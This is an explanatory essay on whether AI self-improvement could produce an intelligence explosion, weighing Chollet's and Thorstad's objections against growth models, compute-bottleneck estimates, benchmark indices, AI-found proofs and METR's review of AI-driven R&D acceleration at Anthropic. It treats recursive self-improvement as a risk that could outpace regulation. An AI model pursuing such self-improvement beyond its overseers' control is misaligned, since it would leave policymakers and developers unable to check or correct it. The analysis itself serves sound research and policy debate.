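In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that people who expect an explosion misunderstand both intelligence and self-improving systems.

Chollet sees a brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that "our environment, not our brain" is now the bottleneck. Chollet argues that someone born with an extraordinary brain 10,000 years ago would not have invented the computer. He also argues that most human intelligence is stored in books, tools and institutions, and that it took a whole civilisation, not one brain, to develop AI. He infers that giving a machine a better "brain" would not let it design something much better than itself.

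Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, replied within days in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky called this "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee".

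Chollet is right that a brain needs suitable surroundings, but AI research may be an unusually easy case. Most of it happens on computers, where an AI can change a program, run it and see whether the result improved. AI models also learn from much of what civilisation has written down. The machine in Good's argument needn't be a single mind, either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers could replace about 20 million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher a day. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

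Chollet also argues that scientific progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially, because each discovery makes the next one harder. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects intelligence to increase linearly too, with the advance of civilisation and AI.

The pattern of exponential effort producing linear progress doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion can happen. Suppose a company doubles its research effort every year, and its software becomes twice as efficient every year. On a chart where each doubling is one step up, progress is a straight line. If the software then takes over the research, each doubling of its efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so effort keeps doubling without more computers and the line stays straight. If efficiency doubled slightly more than once for each doubling of effort,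 the line would bend upwards, and if slightly less, it would flatten. The original pattern is consistent with all three cases, so the critic needs to know how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort.

### Thorstad on growth

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He objects to the hypothesis that self-improving AI will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks it should be uncontroversial that this hypothesis is false, although he doesn't say that physics rules it out. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence and that its defenders haven't supplied it.

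Even exponential growth may be too slow for the hypothesis. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Defenders therefore tend to use hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad points out that growth like this seldom lasts. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbola to the world's population and found that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

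Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that replacing the researchers with machines wouldn't help, because easy discoveries would be just as scarce for the machines.

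But unlike a new drug, an AI that is better at research joins the workforce that developed it, so the number of researchers grows as new ideas become harder to find. Thorstad could answer that even a small fall in productivity becomes enormous over many rounds of improvement. That is true, but a small increase in the workforce also compounds, so the examples alone can't show which effect is larger.

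His argument about bottlenecks starts from arithmetic. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and leave the remaining tenth alone, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. For an intelligence explosion, that tenth might be building chip factories or waiting for an experiment to finish. Such a bottleneck would prevent infinite growth, but a tenfold speed-up would still bring ten years of progress in one, which most people would call an explosion.

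Thorstad also denies that intelligence grows as fast as the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, exponential increases in computing power have led to only linear gains in performance.

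Whether growth in intelligence looks steady or exponential depends partly on the choice of units. When a chess program gains rating points at a steady rate, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Since intelligence has no natural unit, nobody can say whether points or odds are the right measure. Thorstad can fairly ask anyone who predicts a thousandfold increase in intelligence to explain what would increase. Engineers can avoid this difficulty by measuring the efficiency of software instead.

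The defences Thorstad examines have weaknesses. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionally more intelligent machines, and cited Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and helped invent the computer. As Thorstad says, this example comes from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still left to make, so it can't show that the proportion would hold through many later rounds of design.

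*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, separates a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one that is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. An abstract for a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but rapid, safety-relevant gains as credible. Thorstad's arguments are strongest against growth over many orders of magnitude and apply much less to a burst that lasts a year or two and then runs out.

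### How long each doubling takes

Whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research is a question that simple mathematics can make precise. Suppose AI does all the research needed to improve AI software, using a fixed stock of computer chips. Let A be the efficiency of the software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let Q be the total research done so far, and let r, the returns to research effort, be the number of times A doubles for each doubling of Q:

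$$A\propto Q^{r},\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q\propto A^{1/r}$$

Each time A doubles, Q grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If r is 0.5, for example, it takes four times as much. But the workforce is now twice as large, so the time needed changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{\,1/r-1}$$

If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate Chan and colleagues use for the recent pace of software progress. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient.

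| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 65 months | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 months | 28 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 7 days | 15 months |

When r is above 1, the model's doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, which is 16 months if r is 1.9 and about 41 months if r is 1.2. No real software can become infinitely efficient, so the model must fail at some point, and r must eventually drop below 1. Chan and colleagues accept this and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. They add that economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than the growth the models are now being used to predict.

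The growth model may well fail long before it reaches infinity. Some steps in research have to happen in order, and a large training run can take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid the wait by improving an AI model after its main training, or by finding ways to train with less computation. But a doubling every seven days would leave no time for a three-month run.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) analyses this delay using a number, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, that compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how much harder the research has become. When this number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next. If the number is 1.5 and a new generation takes six months, those effects can grow by at most about 50% every six months, however much research happens in between.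 As the remaining discoveries become harder, the number can fall below 1 again, which would end the explosion.

If r is below 1, acceleration can't sustain itself, but a burst of rapid progress is still possible. Suppose r is 0.7 and automation suddenly makes the research workforce ten times larger. If research also becomes ten times faster, the first doubling takes about two weeks instead of 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes longer than the one before, but the first eight would take about 13 months in total, compared with three years at the old pace. This estimate ignores any shortage of chips for experiments and assumes that research speeds up in proportion to the workforce.

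### Estimates of r

Thorstad's own example of computer chips suggests a high value of r. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 21 times in all. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold over the same period, so companies needed about eighteen times the effort to keep up the pace. That is a little over four doublings of effort for 21 doublings of transistors, which makes r roughly 5. As Chan and colleagues explain, such figures count spending on equipment as well as people, so the value for researchers alone would be lower. Chips also couldn't design their successors without a great deal of human help. But r can be well above 1 even when research productivity falls severely.

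For AI software, Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025. Ho and Whitfill compared past improvements in three areas of AI research with growth in the number of researchers, which they measured by counting the people who published papers in each area. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% ranges for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values below 1. Counting authors may give too many researchers or too few, depending on where one draws the boundary of a field. Computing power also grew enormously over the period, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from that growth, which would make the estimates too high. They may also be too low, because they leave out improvements that companies make after a model's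 main training.

Another problem is that the estimates track how much computation it takes to train a model to a given level, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. Training efficiency and running efficiency may improve at different rates. If a better-trained model is a more capable researcher, forecasters also have to decide how many ordinary researchers it is worth. Chan and colleagues assume a simple proportion and call the assumption potentially questionable.

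They use a slightly more general equation for the growth of software efficiency:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

E is the size of the research workforce, λ measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to it, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this version, r equals λ/β. If E grows in proportion to A, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Setting λ to 1 gives the simpler formula.

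Averaging the three areas gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

A value of 1.40 for λ is surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work, which would put λ below 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would still take only about 23 months, instead of 17. The conclusion therefore depends far less on λ being so high than on r staying above 1 and on nothing else holding the research back.

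### Computing power as a bottleneck

The supply of chips is the most likely limit on an intelligence explosion. An AI system doing research needs chips both to run and to test its ideas. A million brilliant AI researchers sharing one small computer for their experiments may spend most of their time waiting to use it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with a production function, an equation for how much useful research comes from a given amount of computing power, K, and a given amount of thinking, L:

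$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ sets the relative importance of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If σ is large, clever planning can replace many experiments. For example, suppose the two inputs are equally important, computing power stays fixed and thinking increases a thousandfold.

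| σ | How much useful research increases |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all |
| 0.5 | About 2 times |
| 1 | About 32 times |
| 2.58 | About 330 times |

When σ is below 1, extra thinking can't raise output past a ceiling, which is double the starting level in the example with σ at 0.5. A software-only explosion could then happen only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced. But in that case a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, computing power stops mattering in the long run, and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1.

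They estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. The more companies respond to such a change by buying extra computing power for each employee, the better a substitute one input probably is for the other. Their estimate was 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

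Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may learn about the best current models only from experiments nearly as large as those models. The best models have grown so quickly that a full-sized experiment has become more expensive, even though computation has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments a company could afford instead of its raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ were zero, an explosion on fixed hardware would stall immediately.

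The data can't show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for how much computing power most companies used for research. A press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. They admit that this assumes the number of full-sized experiments never changed, so their lower estimate "could be badly wrong".

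Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates of σ would still hold, but nobody knows whether that factor stayed constant.

More efficient software doesn't remove this bottleneck by itself. If it halves the computing power an experiment needs, companies can also train models that would have needed twice as much before, and the next experiment has to be run at that larger scale. Better predictions from small experiments would help more. Researchers can already learn something about a large model by training much smaller ones, and AI might extend this technique. But some ideas work well only in large models, and small tests could easily miss them.

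### Partly automated research

The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 examine whether today's partly automated research could already accelerate itself, and find more ways it could stall.

Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that continues without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite in finite time, a much stricter standard than making years of progress in months. By their condition, acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three quantities is greater than 1. The quantities are how much more efficient the software gets for a given increase in research, how much that efficiency improves the AI's abilities, and how much those improved abilities speed up research.

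They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Based on how scores have risen with computing power, they calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

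The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that its AI makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even if it were right and the whole gain had come since that release, productivity would have risen by about 9% a point. To meet the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive over those 16 points.

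Acceleration probably wasn't self-sustaining over that period, but it may become so soon, because the 9% is an average over more than a year and the effect of each additional point seems to be rising. The figures also come mostly from engineers' impressions of their own work, so they are a poor basis for a precise forecast.

The paper also distinguishes between AI that gets better at AI research and AI that gets better at everything. Tasks such as making a program run faster are easy to check automatically, and an AI can practise them over and over. It might improve quickly at such tasks while making slow progress at managing a hospital or judging which scientific questions matter. A feedback loop in AI research could then run for some time without producing superintelligence in the Statement's sense.

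Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth to come in spurts. Suppose that two processes each account for half the cost of running an AI model, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost almost in half, and further improvements to it save almost nothing. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stall until the other process caught up.

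Another possible brake is that improvements in software may depend on growth in hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) cites experiments in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about 2.6-fold came from improvements that help equally at every scale, and the rest came from changes whose benefits depend on the size of the training run. If computing power stopped growing, software might improve far more slowly than in the past, and every estimate of r from that period would be too high.

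Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Models that combine the two treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible.

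An intelligence explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its share of the work almost instantly, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers stays fixed.

Tadepalli measures capability by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. The length of the tasks that the best models can complete in half of their attempts has recently been doubling about every four months. He estimates that each doubling automates around 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. To measure efficiency, he compares the falling cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance with the growth in research staff.

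As with r, values above 1 favour an explosion. The result for capability is 3.45, and for efficiency only 1.07. When he varied the uncertain inputs across the range of published evidence, both exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations can't make up for weak data. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast AI is becoming more efficient. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten or more.

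Even the result of 1.07 implies only a very gentle explosion. In the simple formula, each doubling would take about 96% as long as the last, so the software would have to double more than fifty times before progress became ten times faster. Physical limits or a shortage of new ideas would almost certainly intervene first. Whether r is just above or just below 1 therefore matters less than economists' interest in the threshold suggests. A burst that changes the world within a year or two would require a much higher value of r or a large one-off jump in the workforce.

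Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely than his results suggest. It also leaves out the full automation of research and AI that is better than any human at choosing what to investigate, both of which could make an explosion more likely.

For comparison, he lists another low estimate, from Ege Erdil and colleagues, who put r at 0.83 for computer chess. Together, the published figures support neither a confident prediction of an explosion nor the claim that one cannot happen. Critics can reasonably say that the evidence for an explosion, which requires r above 1, is thin, but this is not evidence that r is below 1.

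### Reaching superintelligence without an explosion

Even without an explosion, steady progress could still lead to superintelligence, just as it took computers past the best human chess players. The growth model has no ceiling even when r is below 1. On fixed hardware, percentage growth slows, but efficiency eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power r/(1 − r). If r is 0.7, the power is about 2.3, so ten times as long brings about 200 times the efficiency.

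Hardware isn't fixed either. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and software efficiency about threefold. Together they increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years, even if neither rate rises. Growth in hardware may slow as companies run short of electricity or money, and nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need. But these trends don't depend on machines designing their successors, and companies can spend what they earn from AI on more chips even if the AI never writes any of its own code.

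Ruling out an explosion would therefore make a ban less urgent without making it unnecessary. If a legislature needed two years to pass a law, and AI research became ten times faster during that time, the law would come after the equivalent of twenty years of progress at the old pace. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments have to prepare in advance, because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. A ban that took effect only when someone was about to finish a superintelligence might also come too late, so some proposals would prohibit recursive self-improvement itself.

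If progress stayed gradual, a limit set slightly too high would be less dangerous, because legislators would probably have time to lower it. Researchers would also have more time to test whether their safety methods still worked on more capable systems.

Even without an explosion, though, gradual progress could produce superintelligence within a few years if AI is already close. Gradual progress also offers no obvious moment to act, since a developer can always say that its next model is only slightly better than the last. Waiting for clear signs of an explosion is risky too. Burtsev shows that AI could start contributing to its own improvement before anyone noticed a change in the speed of research, and that more money and chips can also make progress fast. A government that waited for a visible explosion before legislating would have to pass its law when each month of delay would do the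 most harm.

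## What working AI systems show about the disputed points

Three of the disagreements so far are partly about checkable facts. Critics who deny that "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning tend to expect machines to improve at different abilities separately. Critics who believe in a ceiling expect machines to stop improving near the best human performance. Critics of the intelligence explosion doubt that AI can do much to speed up its own development. By late 2026 there was evidence on all three, though it was much stronger on the second than on the others.

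### Many tests on one scale

Developers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks and stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, describes a way to combine many benchmarks into one long scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

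The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who have answered different exam questions. Each model m gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark b gets a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a slope, α, for how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, it should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty should score 73%, and one 30 points above it should score 95%. A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, not every model has to take every test. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models have taken both sets of tests.

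Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the original GPT-4 scores 125.8 and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154.0. Small differences mean little because the margins of error are wide. GPT-5.2 scores 152.0, but with a range of 149.0 to 157.0, it may be better than Gemini 3 Pro.

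The evidence that AI has a single general ability comes from how well one number accounts for the scores. The index's existence doesn't show that there is such an ability, because the formula assumes one and a program could fit one number to almost any table of scores.

A single general factor accounts for most of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that the best single combination of scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among models, and that three combinations together accounted for about 97%. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and needed three factors, which they identified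 as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

These results count against Pinker's picture of AI as a series of separate gadgets. They are also better evidence than human *g* because they come from machines. But scale explains part of the pattern. Larger models trained on more text do better at almost everything, so any sample that mixes small models with large ones will produce a big general factor. Among the best models of a given year, which are more alike in size, differences in their strengths may matter more. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score, so the studies can't show whether other abilities follow the same pattern.

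Even a perfect correlation wouldn't mean that machines are close to beating people at everything. Here is an invented example.

| | Programming test | Judgement test |
|---|---|---|
| Model from year 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Model from year 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Model from year 3 | 80 | 30 |
| Best human | 50 | 70 |

A single factor explains every difference among the three models, because each gain in programming comes with a gain in judgement. Yet the newest model is far above the best human at programming and far below at judgement. If judgement kept rising by 10 points a year, the models would take four more years to match the best human at it. The statistical studies compare models only with one another, so they don't test a claim of dominance, which compares a model with people.

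The choice of tests also affects the index, which is a mild form of the problem of weights. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic calculates its own version from internal and external benchmarks, so a model's score there can differ from the one Epoch AI gives it.

### Weak spots in strong models

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, but it also showed basic weaknesses. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. In March 2026, a study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

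These findings fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction better than either extreme. AI abilities do rise together to a large extent, but some lag behind, including important ones. A better test would track models' lowest scores instead of their average. Researchers could keep a large set of tasks out of training data, include several hundred research proposals whose results later became known, and compare each new model with the best human on each task. If the general index rose another 20 points, as it did between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but models got no better at telling good proposals from bad ones, the critics would have a strong case. If models also surpassed the best humans in their weakest abilities, the dispute about how to weight different abilities would no longer matter in practice.

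### Proofs that people had failed to find

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each object gets one of a fixed number of colours. Every rule links two objects, and the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing a colour for one object settles the colours of everything connected to it. The conjecture addresses the case where no colouring obeys every rule. For any small ε, if there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which at least 1 − ε of the rules can hold from puzzles in which at most ε can. If ε is 0.01, for example, the task is to tell whether at least 99% of the rules can hold or at most 1%.

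Suppose a teacher wants to divide a school into two teams so that as many pairs of quarrelling pupils as possible are on different teams. A fast method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division. Mathematicians had already shown that guaranteeing even 88% in every case would be NP-hard if the conjecture were true. The AI proof shows that it is NP-hard without assuming the conjecture.

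The theorem sets a limit on computation that also applies to the system that found it. Unless P equals NP, no future AI will have a fast method that always guarantees 88%. But the same limit applies to people, and it concerns the worst cases, so it gives no reason to expect AI to stop improving near human ability. A computer proved the theorem after the best human specialists had failed to do so for 24 years.

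OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The result implies that the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle, is true in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

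AI systems also proved a conjecture in quantum computing that Scott Aaronson, who had debated superintelligence with Pinker, made with Andris Ambainis. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), in The Quantum Insider, reports that a start-up's research system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

Together with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, these proofs show that the best human performance isn't a ceiling for finding mathematical proofs. They are also evidence against the abstraction barrier, the idea that AI trained on human work may be confined to human concepts. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof uses a completely new construction. Penrose's theory of the mind also looks less plausible.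 If human mathematical understanding depends on physics that no computer can simulate, it is strange that computers can prove theorems that people with this understanding had failed to prove.

The machines' lead over human mathematicians is harder to judge. Companies choose which problems to attack and which results to announce, so a list of successes doesn't show how often the systems fail. Several famous problems, including P versus NP, were still unsolved in late November. Some progress also relied on human ideas. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes AI-assisted searches that broke a record for elliptic curves, a kind of equation, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

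### From mathematics to other fields

A program such as Lean can check a mathematical proof quickly and with near certainty, so an AI can make a huge number of attempts, discard the failures and learn from the successes. Most fields have no such check. The proofs are therefore good evidence of what AI can do in fields with quick, reliable checks, such as parts of programming and algorithm design. They are much weaker evidence about a task such as negotiating a treaty, where the results come late and people disagree about what counts as success.

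Finding proofs is also only part of mathematics. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Someone who agrees can say that machines have surpassed people at one impressive mathematical task and still ask whether people or machines are better at choosing questions or explaining answers.

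These results on proofs don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that chance leaves AI little room to beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance plays no part in whether a proof is valid. To test it, organisers could give an AI and several trained teams the same information, ask them several hundred questions about the coming year and compare their errors. If the AI's errors were much smaller, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about how close people are to the limit. If everyone's errors were nearly the same size, the result would support their prediction for that task, but would provide little evidence about tasks less affected by chance.

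### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives many of the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

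METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. The main public evidence for it is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
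| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own figure could be the better guide. The public data don't show which explanation is right.

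METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. But it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause.

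In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding Anthropic back. The article also quotes METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

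Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. It also dropped, midway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

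Comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report shows why outside access matters. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, and it considered a speedup above two times plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

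METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

### Does a doubled pace mean a loop?

The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it compared. The speedup seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. So a new method can produce a lasting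 increase in speed without any feedback loop. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, almost exactly when that earlier speedup began, so the new acceleration appears to come on top of the earlier one.

Another innocent explanation, raised in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above earlier models, may simply have been a larger type of model. In that case, the jump could be temporary. METR's finding about training compute counts against this, though some of the evidence is confidential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that a single jump at Mythos fits the public models alone, but not Anthropic's unreleased models. Including the unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

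"Twice as fast" also depends partly on how the index spaces its scores, because nobody can show that a rise from 130 to 140 is the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated too, which makes the newest models the hardest to place. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in general.

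If the doubling is real and AI caused most of it, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works through the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three. If algorithms instead contributed two-thirds of the old total, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

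Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that experiments and thinking matter equally, so that the pace of discovery, S, depends on experimental computing power, K, and research labour, L, as

$$S\propto\sqrt{KL}$$

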